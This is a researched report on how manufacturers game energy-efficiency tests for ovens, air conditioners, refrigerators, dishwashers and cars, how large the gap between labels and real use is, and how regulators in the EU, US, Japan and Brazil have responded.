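A larger appliance gets a larger reference consumption, so a manufacturer can improve the energy efficiency index by increasing the appliance's measured volume. Under the European oven standard, laboratories had to measure the volume after removing any part that the user instructions described as not essential. The instructions for one oven included a yoghurt recipe that called for a compartment without accessories or shelves, so the laboratory had to measure the oven without its shelf guides.

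This gave a volume of 71 litres, whereas ANTICSS measured 62 litres with the guides in place. The oven used 0.71 kWh per cycle in both cases, but its index was 83.5 at the larger volume and 87.7 at the smaller one. A lower index is better, although Oeko-Institut's report at one point calls the higher figure more favourable. The reference consumption works out to about 0.85 kWh for a 71-litre oven and 0.81 kWh for a 62-litre one. To reach 83.5 with the guides in, the manufacturer would have had to cut consumption to about 0.68 kWh, for example with better insulation.

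As with the dishwasher, the energy class stayed the same, at A for both volumes. But the label also shows the volume, and a buyer may well choose an oven by it. ANTICSS treated the recipe as a jeopardy effect because it appeared in the ordinary user manual, so an owner could follow it, though few people bake without shelves. The project's overview lists a second oven as borderline for the same reason but gives no figures for it.

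Manufacturers can exploit similar ambiguities in the measurement of refrigerator volume, according to Tait and Spiliotopoulos.

### A rating that rises with consumption

In Brazil, some manufacturers improved the ratings of their air conditioners by making them perform worse in one of the tests (Silva, Souza and colleagues, *Lower efficiency but a higher efficiency rating*). Inmetro, the metrology institute that runs Brazil's energy label, had published the individual test readings behind its ratings. In August 2021 two companies pointed out, in confidence, that one air conditioner had used more electricity in every test than another of the same capacity and still had a better rating.

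The rating in question is the *cooling seasonal performance factor*, which is the heat an air conditioner removes over a year divided by the electricity it uses. A higher figure is better. Laboratories can't run a machine for a year, so an international standard, ISO 16358, estimates the annual figure from two compulsory tests and an optional third one:

| Test | Product 1 | Product 2 | Extra power used by product 2 |
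|---|---|---|---|
| Full load, 35 °C outdoors | 975 W | 1,140 W | 17% |
| Half load, 35 °C outdoors | 355 W | 587 W | 65% |
| Half load, 29 °C outdoors (optional) | 275 W | 310 W | 13% |
| **Rating from the two compulsory tests** | 5.41 | 3.48 | |
| **Rating from all three tests** | 6.20 | 7.60 | |

The optional test has a good purpose. Air conditioners with better motors and valves save the most energy in mild weather, and the tests at 35 °C miss those savings. The optional test raised product 1's rating by 15%, roughly the gain Inmetro had hoped to encourage, but it more than doubled product 2's rating.

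The reason is a straight line. When a manufacturer uses the optional test, the standard draws a line through the two half-load readings and extends it to lower temperatures. For an outdoor temperature T:

power at T = reading at 29 °C − (29 − T) × (reading at 35 °C − reading at 29 °C) / 6

The readings for product 1 differ by 80 W over six degrees, so its line falls by 13.3 W for each degree the temperature drops and gives 222 W at 25 °C. The readings for product 2 differ by 277 W, so its line falls by 46.2 W per degree and gives 125 W at 25 °C. The lines cross just below 28 °C, and at any lower temperature product 2 appears to use less power than product 1. Its line reaches zero near 22 °C and is negative below that, which would mean the air conditioner generated electricity.

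The weakness is easier to see after rearranging the formula for 25 °C:

power at 25 °C = 5/3 × reading at 29 °C − 2/3 × reading at 35 °C

Because of the minus sign, each additional watt at 35 °C lowers the 25 °C estimate by two-thirds of a watt. A steep line was supposed to indicate low consumption in mild weather, but high consumption in hot weather makes it just as steep.

Extending the line can do harm because air conditioners run mostly below 29 °C. Inmetro's table of typical use puts 1,467 of the year's 2,080 hours at 21 to 27 °C, cooler than either test temperature.

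The standard assumes that the need for cooling rises linearly from zero at 20 °C to the machine's full capacity at 35 °C. At 25 °C the need is a third of full capacity, or two-thirds of what the machine delivers at half load, so the machine switches on and off. With a penalty for the switching, its average power in the calculation is about 73% of the power on the line. That is 161 W for product 1, or 41 kWh over the 253 hours at 25 °C, and 91 W for product 2, or 23 kWh. The next table repeats this calculation for the other temperatures, with the standard's usual switching penalty.

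| Outdoor temperature | Hours a year | Line for product 1 | Line for product 2 | Energy for product 1 | Energy for product 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | 130 | 168 W | −59 W | 4 kWh | −1 kWh |
| 22 °C | 167 | 182 W | −13 W | 10 kWh | −1 kWh |
| 23 °C | 231 | 195 W | 33 W | 21 kWh | 4 kWh |
| 24 °C | 271 | 208 W | 79 W | 34 kWh | 13 kWh |
| 25 °C | 253 | 222 W | 125 W | 41 kWh | 23 kWh |
| 26 °C | 226 | 235 W | 172 W | 45 kWh | 33 kWh |
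| 27 °C | 189 | 248 W | 218 W | 45 kWh | 39 kWh |
| 28–38 °C | 613 | | | 269 kWh | 273 kWh |
| **Total** | 2,080 | | | 468 kWh | 382 kWh |

(Because of rounding, the rows don't add up exactly to the totals of 469 and 382 kWh that Silva and colleagues report.) Both machines remove about 2,900 kWh of heat in the year. Dividing that heat by the electricity used gives 6.20 for product 1 and 7.60 for product 2.

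Nearly all of the difference comes from the hours at 21 to 27 °C, where the calculation gives 199 kWh for product 1 and only 109 kWh for product 2. In warmer weather the calculated results are almost equal, although product 2 should do clearly worse, because the standard estimates efficiency at these temperatures partly from the same half-load line. At 29 °C, the estimate for product 2 is 6.46 units of cooling per unit of electricity. The laboratory had measured only 5.67 at that temperature under a lighter load, which should have given a higher efficiency.

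Manufacturers needed no engineering to get a high reading in the half-load test at 35 °C. An air conditioner in a home adjusts its own output, and the owner can't hold it at half load, so the manufacturer configures the machine in the laboratory to deliver exactly half its capacity for the test. The normal way is to slow the compressor, which also cuts its power. Manufacturers that wanted a high reading reduced the airflow instead, so the machine delivered less cooling even though the compressor ran almost as fast as before. In the test reports that Inmetro examined, the airflow in this test was a half or a third of its level in the other two tests.

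Choosing these settings is stronger evidence of intent than the behaviour of LG's refrigerators or the television backlights. Those features saved at least some energy in homes, so a manufacturer could defend them as useful. It is hard to think of a reason to raise an air conditioner's consumption in a test other than to affect its rating. A poor design might explain why product 2 was less efficient at half load than at full load, which is unusual for a machine with a variable-speed compressor. But product 2 didn't do badly at 29 °C, as a poor design probably would have.

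The test-only gain was large. If product 2 had used 15% more power than product 1 in the half-load test at 35 °C, in line with its results in the other two tests, it would have drawn about 408 W, and the same calculation would have given a rating of about 5.5. A Brazilian air conditioner needed a rating of 5.5 for class A from 2023 and needs 7.0 from 2026. Product 2 would therefore have been on the edge of class A under the 2023 limit, but its inflated rating passed the 2026 limit as well. Product 1, the more efficient machine, fell short of 7.0.

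Product 2 was not an isolated case. Inmetro's table listed 43 models in September 2021. Inmetro then introduced a consistency check, which 24 of the models failed, and manufacturers had to declare those 24 again. Some may have failed for reasons other than reduced airflow, since Silva and colleagues do not report how many had it. They knew of no similar case abroad, although countries such as India and Thailand base their labels on variants of the same standard.

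In a 2019 paper cited by Silva and colleagues, Palkowski and two co-authors had already objected that fixing the compressor's speed for this kind of test does not reflect ordinary use, and that market surveillance authorities need the manufacturer's data to repeat the test. They proposed that a good test procedure should also be independent of the manufacturer. The dishwasher standard had the same weakness because it relied on the manufacturer's instructions.

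### Using up the margin for error

A manufacturer can also measure its product honestly and then declare a better value, treating the 10% verification tolerance as an allowance.

For example, a fridge-freezer that uses 270 kWh a year and has a reference consumption of 247 kWh has an index of 109. This puts it in class F, which has been closed to new models since March 2024. If the manufacturer divides its result by 1.1 and declares 245.5 kWh, the index falls to 99.4, so the model is in class E and legal to sell. A market surveillance laboratory that measures 270 kWh will pass it.

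European consumer groups had complained about this practice since 2008. ANEC/BEUC's *Tolerance abuse in Ecodesign Implementing Measures needs to be urgently addressed* (2012) describes manufacturers who used the tolerance to reach a higher energy class or meet the minimum requirements. Market surveillance authorities gathered their own evidence. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/2282* (2016) records that some manufacturers and importers had used the tolerances to set their declared values.

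The best-documented example is lighting, where the same preamble describes the approach as current practice throughout the industry. Without it, many types of lamp, including the halogen bulbs meant to replace incandescent ones, would have disappeared from the market. The industry's trade federation argued that regulators had based the efficiency limits on the values available at the time. If those values already included the tolerance, banning its use would have tightened the limits without anyone deciding to. The Commission accepted that the lamps were at risk and left three lighting regulations unchanged until their next review. The industry's argument about the limits is reasonable, but in making it the industry also conceded that lamps routinely performed worse than their declared values.

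Market surveillance is unlikely to catch a manufacturer that uses only part of the tolerance. Suppose that individual refrigerators of one model vary around their true average with a standard deviation of 3%, and that the laboratory itself is accurate. If the manufacturer uses the full 10% tolerance, the first unit fails half the time. The authority then tests three more, and their average also fails half the time, so the model is rejected in one check out of four. If the manufacturer instead divides the true average by 1.05, using about half the tolerance, the chance of rejection drops to about one in 6,000. The second round helps the manufacturer because the authority ignores the unit that already failed. ANEC/BEUC wanted the average to include that unit.

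Results close to a class limit do not prove that a manufacturer has used the tolerance. Il Tempo's *Tests of fridges show positive results* (2026) describes a check of 18 household refrigerators from 14 brands, which authorities in five European countries had bought in shops and online. Declared values were often on the edge between two classes, so a refrigerator declared as E might measure as F and still be within the 10% tolerance. Manufacturers may have used the tolerance to declare a better class, but the same pattern would appear if they designed each model to just reach a class and the laboratory's result came out slightly higher. Honest errors should go both ways, so the check would be more informative if it also counted the refrigerators that did better than their declared class. Some manufacturers do leave a margin in the other direction, as shown by the television that ANTICSS found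 was declared at 23% above its measured consumption.

### Choosing the sample

Instead of an ordinary unit, the manufacturer could submit a *golden sample*, a unit selected or built to do better in the test than the ones in the shops. Tait and Spiliotopoulos point out that regulators have to let manufacturers test advanced prototypes, because otherwise a new model could not get approval in time for full production. A prototype may have tighter door seals or more carefully fitted insulation than the units the factory later makes.

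Simple selection can also produce a golden sample. If the units of a model vary with a standard deviation of 3%, the best of ten will use about 4.6% less energy than the average one. The manufacturer could report that result truthfully, and no later buyer would have reason to expect it. (An AI developer that tests many variants of a model and publishes only the best score benefits from the same effect.)

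There is little public evidence of golden samples in household appliances, though they are much discussed. Tait and Spiliotopoulos give no example, and ANTICSS treated golden samples as a separate problem from circumvention. The closest documented examples are the 16-setting dishwasher and the Brazilian air conditioners with reduced airflow, because in both cases the manufacturer had the test unit specially prepared. But any unit from the same production line would have given the same result after the same preparation, so these were not true golden samples.

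Golden samples should be easier to expose than the other methods, because an authority only has to buy the product in a shop and run the standard test. In the check that Il Tempo describes, 17 of the 18 refrigerators met the European requirements, and the laboratory could not reach a verdict on the other. That is some evidence against large differences between test samples and retail units, at least for refrigerators. It is little evidence against small differences, because a 4.6% advantage from picking the best of ten units is less than half of the verification tolerance.

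## How large is the gap between label and use, and how much of it is gaming?

Appliances in homes have used anything from less energy than their label tests suggested to almost three times as much. Nobody knows how much of this gap comes from gaming for appliances in general. The best measurements are for cars, where about two-thirds of the apparent improvement since 2007 existed only in the test.

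### Four causes of a gap

| Cause | Example | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative test | The test keeps the refrigerator door shut | Meter many models in homes |
| Non-compliance | The maker declares 200 kWh for a model that uses 230 kWh in the official test | Repeat the official test |
| Chance variation | One unit has a poor door seal | Test several units, in more than one laboratory |
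| Test-only gain | A heater turns off only in a 32 °C room | Run a modified test |

Suppose a refrigerator labeled at 200 kWh uses 260 kWh in a family's kitchen. The family may open the door often, or the seal may leak. The maker may have measured 215 kWh and declared 200, and the controller may save 10 kWh only in the laboratory. The electricity meter doesn't show how much each cause contributes to the 60 kWh gap.

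A label that matches household use doesn't prove the manufacturer was honest either. If a hot-room test overstates ordinary use by 20% and a trick in the controller cuts the tested figure by a sixth, the label will match what the appliance uses at home. The model will still look more efficient than a rival that uses the same amount of energy at home but doesn't have the trick.

Oeko-Institut cites a European Commission estimate that 10–25% of products on the EU market do not fully comply with the labelling rules. But that estimate includes shops that display no label and manufacturers that leave out required information, so it does not give the share of products with a wrong consumption figure.

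### Large gaps without gaming

The STEP project (Smart Testing of Energy Products) bought seven televisions, ten refrigerators and freezers, and three dishwashers. It ran the official tests on them and then varied the conditions. The dishwashers show how far a label can be from ordinary use when nobody has cheated. Their label depends on a single programme, Eco, which accounts for only 18% of household use. Baton and colleagues measured the energy per wash in other programmes as well:

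| Model | Eco (used for the label) | Automatic | Eco with extra functions | Intensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 kWh | 1.00 kWh | 1.20 kWh | 1.40 kWh |
| B | 0.89 kWh | 1.11 kWh | 1.33 kWh | 1.35 kWh |
| C | 0.83 kWh | 0.93 kWh | 1.07 kWh | 1.44 kWh |

The intensive programme used 49–73% more energy than Eco. A household that ran Eco for 18% of its washes and the automatic programme for the rest would use about 5% more energy than the label states with model A and 20% more with model B. Model B looks better than model A on the label but uses more energy in the automatic programme. The project found no sign of non-compliance or circumvention in any of the three machines.

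Television labels could overstate or understate energy use. A feature that dims the screen in a dark room cut power by 32–76%, but the official test had no method for measuring it, so owners who left it on could use less than the label stated. Software updates raised the consumption of three sets by about a third when they played an ultra-high-definition clip. Loading refrigerators with packs that stood in for food raised consumption in all three models the project tested this way. One model used 50% more energy in a mode that its owner would expect to save energy.

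STEP tested one unit of each model, so it could not distinguish a bad unit from a bad design. It also chose expensive, popular and efficient models, so its average results do not represent the market. Baton and colleagues reported the most suspicious differences to the authorities but did not name the models publicly.

### Japanese refrigerators

Japan's Top Runner programme bases its efficiency targets on the best product already on the market. For refrigerators, the target was an improvement of about 30% between 1998 and 2004. *Actual energy consumption of top-runner refrigerators in Japan* (Tsurusaki, Iwafune and Shibata, 2006) reports that manufacturers far exceeded it. The average refrigerator shipped in 2004 used 290 kWh a year in the official test, 55% less than in 1998.

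Tsurusaki and colleagues tested two highly efficient refrigerators in a laboratory that simulated ordinary use. The refrigerators consumed two to three times as much electricity as in the official test. A survey of more than 100 refrigerators in homes found a smaller gap, with average consumption 65% above the test value. The survey is the better guide to the typical gap because it covered many more refrigerators, all of them in real kitchens.

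How much of the 55% improvement reached households depends on the size of the gap between test and home use in 1998. The 1998 models averaged about 644 kWh in the test. If the 65% gap also applies to the 2004 models, they used about 479 kWh at home. Given that 2004 figure, home use fell by only 26% if the 1998 models used as much at home as in the test, but by the full 55% if they already used 65% more.

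*What role do industry sector initiatives play in Energy Efficient policy development?* (Saito, 2010) gives figures for four individual models. Saito worked for the Japanese manufacturers' association, which supported a more realistic test. An *inverter* is the electronic control that lets a compressor change speed.

| Model | Inverter | Old label | Actual use | Revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
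| A, 384 litres | No | 380 kWh | 725 kWh | 724 kWh |
| B, 357 litres | No | 380 kWh | 581 kWh | 522 kWh |
| C, 457 litres | Yes | 180 kWh | 522 kWh | 463 kWh |
| D, 425 litres | Yes | 270 kWh | 793 kWh | 733 kWh |

The old label misled buyers about which model to choose. Model D appeared to use 29% less than model B, but it actually used 36% more. The revised test ranked all four models correctly.

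The models with inverters used about 2.9 times their labelled energy, compared with 1.5 and 1.9 times for the other two. One would expect this difference if makers had programmed the electronic controls to suit the old test. But a variable-speed compressor also saves the most energy when it runs steadily with little to cool, so an undemanding test could understate an inverter model's energy use even if its maker hadn't fitted it to the test. The better match with the revised test doesn't show which explanation is right, because more realistic conditions would narrow the gap in either case. Four models are also too few to show a general difference between models with and without inverters.

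### Six models out of 24

ANTICSS looked for gaming directly. It approached 278 experts: 39 from market surveillance authorities, 61 from industry, and 178 from consumer groups, environmental groups and test organisations. The consultation and a search of the literature and the rules produced 39 suspicious cases. The project dropped 21 that were duplicates, ordinary non-compliance or compliant behaviour. The other 18 covered eight product categories, and the project chose three models from each category for testing.

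ANTICSS flagged six of these 24 models. It counted only the dishwasher with special laboratory instructions as clear circumvention. The other five, which it called borderline, were a washing machine, a refrigerator and three ovens.

A paper about the project, published in *Proceeding of the 11th International Conference on Energy Efficiency in Domestic Appliances*, edited by Bertoldi (2023), presents the project's six most interesting results. Five of these are flagged models, and the other is a television that the paper clears, as the final report does. The paper leaves out the sixth flagged model, which is the second oven whose volume the laboratory measured without shelf guides.

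The 25% rate (six out of 24) doesn't show how common suspect appliances are on the market, because the project deliberately looked for them. When an expert had named a model, the project bought it. Otherwise it looked for products with the suspicious feature and preferred those in high efficiency classes, where it expected the most pressure to cheat. If 5% of models on the market had such a feature, a selection method that raised its share fivefold would find six in 24. Even if the sample had been random, six out of 24 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 47%.

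The count may also have missed some gaming. The laboratories tested each model only for particular kinds of suspected gaming, and they could not interpret the results of one set of tests on air conditioners and heat pumps.

### Estimating the lost energy

ANTICSS multiplied the extra consumption of its suspicious models by expected sales in 2020 and by an assumed market share for each practice. The table gives the resulting loss in terajoules (TJ) of primary energy a year, with the assumed market shares in brackets. Primary energy includes the energy lost in power stations.

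| Practice | Low estimate | High estimate | All models with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television backlight | 197 (5%) | 691 (17.5%) | 3,946 (100%) |
| Washing machine tuned to test loads | 41 (5%) | 328 (40%) | 819 (100%) |
| Refrigerator display | 52 (2%) | 325 (12.5%) | 651 (25%) |
| Dishwasher instructions | 88 (2%) | 178 (4%) | 333 (9%) |
| Oven volume | 17 (5%) | 232 (70%) | 232 (70%) |
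| **Total** | **395** | **1,754** | **5,982** |

The totals differ by a factor of 15, almost entirely because of the assumed shares. Experts supplied some of these shares, and where they had no information, the project used 5% for the low estimate.

The television accounts for half of the lowest total and two-thirds of the highest, but it is the only model in the table that ANTICSS cleared. The project found no television that had used the backlight function to get a better label. Without televisions, the three totals fall to about 200, 1,060 and 2,040 TJ.

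These losses look small beside those from ordinary non-compliance. The project's carbon figures imply that the highest total, which includes televisions, is about 0.8 TWh of electricity a year for the appliances sold in one year. If the same practices continued until all appliances in use had been replaced, the loss would rise to about 9.5 TWh a year. Oeko-Institut cites an estimate that non-compliance wastes about as much electricity as Sweden and Hungary use together, which is well over 100 TWh a year. Both figures are rough, and the comparison makes the losses from the five practices in the table look relatively smaller because the non-compliance estimate covers many more kinds of product.

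### Clustering at class limits

Economists can look for signs of gaming in published data without testing any appliances, an approach called *forensic economics*. *Cold case* (Goeschl, 2019) applies it to European refrigerator labels. Houde's *Bunching with the Stars* examines American products that cluster at the Energy Star threshold.

If class C ends at an index of 64, and manufacturers declare many more models at 63 or 64 than at 65 or 66, they are probably responding to the limit. The evidence is stronger if the cluster moves when the limit does. But the cluster does not show how they respond, because several responses produce the same pattern. A manufacturer may have added just enough insulation to reach class C, which is what the label should encourage. It may also have used the verification tolerance, tuned the controls to the test, or withdrawn a model that narrowly missed the class.

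Independent tests could narrow this down. A laboratory could buy 20 models that declare an index just inside a limit and 20 that declare one well away from any limit. If manufacturers near the limits are using half of the 10% tolerance, the first group should exceed its declared consumption by about 5 percentage points more than the second. With a variation of 3% between units, the standard error of that difference is about one percentage point, so the effect would be easy to see. The tests would not detect controls that respond to the test, because those would work just as well in the independent laboratory.

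A search for clustering can also miss gaming altogether. If every manufacturer gains 10% on every model in the test but not in use, the whole distribution shifts and no extra cluster appears.

### What fuel cards revealed about cars

For cars, researchers have what is missing for appliances, which is a long record of real consumption under a test that stayed the same. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, used data from a Dutch company whose customers pay for fuel with a card and enter their odometer reading at the pump. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million fuel purchases by about 266,000 drivers, and calculated for each one:

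performance gap = (fuel use on the road − official fuel use) / official fuel use

A car with an official rating of 4 litres per 100 km that uses 6 litres on the road has a gap of 50%. For cars released between 1998 and 2006, the average gap was between 12% and 20%. In 2007, the European Union announced binding limits on carbon emissions, which depend directly on fuel use, and it phased them in from 2012 to 2015. Several countries also began to tax cars by their official emissions. If manufacturers had left their cars unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per vehicle.

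The official ratings then improved from 6.2 litres for 2006 models to less than 4 litres for 2014 models. Fuel use on the road improved much less, from 6.5 litres for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models, and by then the average gap was almost 55%. Reynaert and Sallee concluded that about 65% of the apparent gain in fuel economy since the policy began was false.

The gap's growth is much better evidence of gaming than its size. An unrepresentative test could explain a steady gap of 15%, but not why the gap more than tripled under the same test just as a good result became more valuable. The gap also grew at all ten makes with the most data, so one dishonest company can't explain the growth.

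Reynaert and Sallee checked several other explanations. After they adjusted for car model, fuel type, distance driven, and the month and year of each purchase, the gap still grew by about 41 percentage points between the oldest cars and the 2014 models. Adjusting for the car's age reduced this to 34 points. People might also drive less carefully when fuel costs them less, but then the gap should have grown faster for diesel cars, which are cheaper to run, and it didn't.

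Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so the gap may differ for private owners. Because the limits applied to all manufacturers and came with years of warning, there was also no unaffected group for comparison. The 65% is an estimate of all test-only gain, whether deliberate or not. It includes gains from testers taping over a car's seams or overinflating its tyres, as well as from engines that happened to work best at the speeds in the test.

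### Can buyers benefit from gaming?

Reynaert and Sallee also argue that gaming can leave car buyers better off, even if it fools them completely. They start with a market that has no emissions limit, where a false rating hurts buyers. It leads some of them to buy the wrong car, and it lets the manufacturer charge more because the car seems cheaper to run.

An emissions limit changes how gaming affects prices. To comply honestly, a manufacturer has to sell more of its efficient models, for instance by charging more for the large cars that many buyers prefer. Gaming the test avoids much of this cost, and competition leads manufacturers to pass part of the saving on to buyers through lower prices. Misleading ratings still lead some buyers to choose the wrong car, but in simulations of the European market this loss was about a tenth as large as the benefit from lower prices. The calculation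 doesn't count the fuel a car uses beyond its rating as a separate loss, because the same car would have used just as much with an honest rating.

The calculation leaves out the environmental damage that the limit was meant to reduce, and Reynaert and Sallee do not claim that gaming is good for society. They value the difference between apparent and actual emission cuts at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, assuming $40 of damage per ton of carbon. They also found that the limit roughly tripled what a single manufacturer could gain by gaming while its rivals stayed honest.

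The result also depends on how manufacturers would have complied without gaming. In the simulations they change which cars they sell, but in practice they could also have fitted better engines. Buyers would then have received real fuel savings in return for higher prices, so gaming would probably have benefited buyers less.

For appliances, the argument applies best to minimum standards, because honest compliance with them can also raise prices. It does not justify gaming the test to reach a better label class. A manufacturer that moves a refrigerator from C to B by gaming the test can charge more for it, and the buyer gets nothing for the extra money.

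### Savings in homes

Official estimates of energy savings often rely on the labels. One study in Bertoldi's volume estimates that more efficient refrigerators saved Turkey 4,120 GWh in 2020, based on sales in each energy class and an assumed volume of 450 litres, so any gain that appears only in the test counts as a saving. *How Effective are Energy Labels?*, by Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven, also uses sales data, from four countries, to study the 2021 reform of the EU label. These data show which refrigerators people bought, but not how much electricity the refrigerators used at home.

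Measurements in homes are harder to dismiss. Saito reports that the Japanese manufacturers' association metered refrigerators in 30 homes in late 2008. It measured each household's old refrigerator, made between 1993 and 2001, for 12 days and then a new one for another 12. Estimated annual consumption fell 44%, from 819 to 462 kWh, although the new refrigerators were 16% larger and people opened them slightly more often.

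Some of this difference may come from wear in the old refrigerators. *Investigating the real life energy consumption* (2021), a German study, stresses that policy should account for such efficiency losses. The trial was also short, and the industry ran it. But a trick that works only under test conditions could not have produced a 44% fall in people's kitchens.

France has a longer record. Dupret, Andreau and Kreitz, also in the volume edited by Bertoldi, describe a project that installed 2,500 sensors in 100 homes and recorded consumption every ten minutes from April 2019. Comparisons with earlier measurement campaigns show that

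- freezers used far less electricity than in 1996;
- lighting used 60% less than in 2004, mainly because LEDs had replaced older bulbs;
- washing machines improved until 2015 and then levelled off.

The authors concluded that European regulation had worked very well. But the samples were small, and the comparison can't separate the effect of regulation from technical progress that would have happened anyway.

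The same study found a possible case of gaming. Almost three-quarters of the refrigerators and freezers were officially rated for tropical or subtropical climates, although they were in French homes. The efficiency index formula at the time included a correction for such models, and the researchers suspected that manufacturers had used it to reach a better energy class.

By 2019, total consumption for refrigerators and freezers had almost stopped falling, at only 1% less per household than in 2015. One reason suggested in the paper, unrelated to testing, is that the average home had 1.8 of these appliances, up from 1.4 in 1996.

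## What did regulators change, and did it work?

Regulators have banned circumvention, varied test conditions to expose it, made tests more realistic, required independent checks and published more test data. The clearest results come from Japan's revised refrigerator test and Brazil's correction to its air-conditioner rating, because figures show what each change did. The effect of the legal bans is much harder to judge.

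### Bans on circumvention

The EU's energy labelling law of 2017 (Regulation 2017/1369) forbids products designed to change their performance automatically in a test to get a better result. Rules for refrigerators, dishwashers, washing machines and other products repeated the ban in 2019. Beveridge & Diamond's *The EU's Ecodesign Directive*, an alert from an American law firm, quotes the standard wording, which covers products that can detect a test and automatically alter their performance to reach a more favourable level for a declared value.

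Section 429.102 of the US federal energy regulations, as reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, prohibits the "deliberate use of controls or features" to circumvent a test procedure and produce unrepresentative results. The ban doesn't require the product to detect the test, so it could apply to a television feature that dims the picture for any fast-moving content. The Department of Energy can order more tests or ask a court for an injunction, but it can fine a company only for a knowing violation.

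Beveridge & Diamond argue that the European ban is broader because a company is liable whether or not it acted deliberately. The ban's wording only partly supports this, because an authority has to show that the company designed the product to detect a test, and the phrase "with the aim of" seems to require a purpose as well. A manufacturer could say that it designed a storage mode to save energy while the household sleeps, and authorities rarely have internal documents that prove otherwise.

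In 2024 the EU adopted a wider ban in its new ecodesign law, the Ecodesign for Sustainable Products Regulation. Article 40, as published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, closely follows the definition of circumvention that the ANTICSS project had proposed. Besides products that detect a test, it covers

- products pre-set to perform differently at the time of testing;
- special test instructions that alter a product to improve its result;
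- products designed to perform worse soon after the owner starts using them.

The new law also reduces the need to prove intent. If a product can detect a test and automatically changes its performance in response, the law treats it as designed to alter its behaviour under test. The authority still has to link the change to a more favourable result, but it can do that with measurements. The penalties section lists "the intentional or negligent character" of a breach as a factor in setting the penalty, which implies that a company can break the law unintentionally.

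The table shows how the wording of each ban would apply to practices from earlier sections if all those practices had happened in both markets. A court might read the wording differently.

| Practice | EU product rules of 2019 | EU law of 2024 | US ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator turns heaters off only near the test temperature | Covered | Covered | Covered if deliberate |
| Manufacturer sets an air conditioner to run badly in one test | Probably not covered | Covered | Probably covered if deliberate |
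| Only laboratories receive instructions to remove a dishwasher rack | Not covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Washing machine uses more energy after its first few dozen washes | Probably not covered | Covered | Probably covered if deliberate |
| Washing machine is economical near the official loads, in homes too | Not covered | Probably not covered | Unclear |
| Yoghurt recipe lets the laboratory measure a bigger oven | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear |

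The last two rows are jeopardy effects, which a ban on circumvention can't easily cover. If a washing machine is efficient at 5 kg both in the test and at home, its behaviour doesn't change under test, and the fault lies in a procedure that uses only two loads. The 2024 law addresses such faults separately, by requiring authorities that act against a product to state whether the cause was the product or a shortcoming in the standard.

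Article 40 also applies only to products for which the Commission has set requirements under the new law. According to *Ecodesign for Sustainable Products Regulation (ESPR) 2024/1781*, an online summary, older product rules stay in force until new ones replace them. An appliance still under the 2019 rules is therefore subject to the narrower ban.

There is little public evidence that regulators have caught anyone under either ban. Beveridge & Diamond report American penalties "into the millions of dollars", but these were for products that missed the efficiency standards, and the firm gives no example of a penalty for circumvention. The lack of evidence may mean that few companies circumvent tests, or that authorities seldom find the ones that do.

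### Changing one test condition

An authority that runs only the standard test will not find a product that was fitted to it. CORDIS's *ANTICSS*, a summary of the project on the EU's research portal, calls such detection "rather impossible", since a manipulated product appears to meet every requirement. ANTICSS therefore proposed modified tests, which work as follows:

1. The laboratory runs the standard test.
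2. It repeats the test with one suspect condition slightly changed and everything else the same.
3. It works out how far the result should move for ordinary physical reasons.
4. It compares any unexplained shift with the verification tolerance.
5. If the shift is larger, it runs further tests or asks the manufacturer to explain.

Step 3 requires judgement. A washing machine should use somewhat more energy for 6 kg of laundry than for 5 kg, but not 73% more, as one machine tested by ANTICSS did. Small effects are harder to interpret. The refrigerator clock that switched off after 24 hours added 10.3% to annual consumption, barely more than the 10% tolerance. Refitting the shelf guides in the 71-litre oven raised its energy efficiency index by only 5%, although it cut the measured volume by 13%.

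The verification tolerance is probably too wide for comparing a modified test with the standard one. It allows for differences between units and between laboratories, but both tests can use the same unit in the same laboratory. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 2%, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.8%, and chance alone would rarely produce a shift of more than about 5.5%. But a tighter limit raises the risk of false alarms when a laboratory tries many conditions. With five independent conditions and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, a product that was not fitted to the test has a 23% chance of failing at least one.

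To set such a limit, authorities would need to know how much the results of modified tests vary, and ANTICSS had not established that the tests were repeatable. Repeatability also matters legally, because Article 39 of the 2024 law requires authorities to check compliance using harmonised standards (the official European test methods) or other "reliable, accurate and reproducible methods". A modified test can already justify further investigation, but a manufacturer could challenge a penalty based on it.

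Laboratories could solve the legal problem by agreeing on a modified test and trying it on the same machine in several places. But once a 6 kg load became an official check, designers could tune their machines to 6 kg as well, making the test less useful. An authority could avoid this by validating a range of loads, say 3 to 10 kg, and choosing one without notice. *Guidelines and tools for test laboratories to target circumvention*, by Martin, van Kasteren and colleagues, sets out a testing procedure for market surveillance, so authorities at least have a method to start from.

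### Japan's refrigerator test

Japan had a fairly realistic refrigerator test in 1979, gave it up in 1993 and brought much of it back in 2006. *Final Report by Electric Refrigerator Evaluation Standards Subcommittee*, from the Advisory Committee for Natural Resources and Energy, which advised the Japanese government, records the changes:

| Test introduced | Room temperature | Daily openings of the refrigerator door |
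|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 15 °C for 265 days, 30 °C for 100 days | 50 |
| 1993 | 25 °C | None |
| 1999 | 25 °C | 25 |
| 2006 | 15 °C and 30 °C | 35 |

Japan adopted the closed-door test in 1993 to match the international standard and make results more repeatable. By 2006 the committee considered the test then in use far from actual use. One reason was a heater that keeps the vegetable compartment from freezing. The heater didn't come on in a room at 25 °C, so the test missed its consumption. Because of such heaters, refrigerators with a vegetable compartment between two freezing compartments used about 70 kWh a year more than those with other layouts.

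The 2006 revision drew on surveys of homes, in which researchers measured temperatures in 23 kitchens and checked how close refrigerators stood to the wall in about 1,300 households. The new test placed the refrigerator 5 cm from the wall instead of 30 cm, added bottles of water to stand in for food, and kept features such as the automatic ice maker running.

The average declared consumption of refrigerators almost doubled, from 290 kWh a year for 2004 models under the old test to about 572 kWh for 2005 models under the new one, even though they had probably become more efficient.

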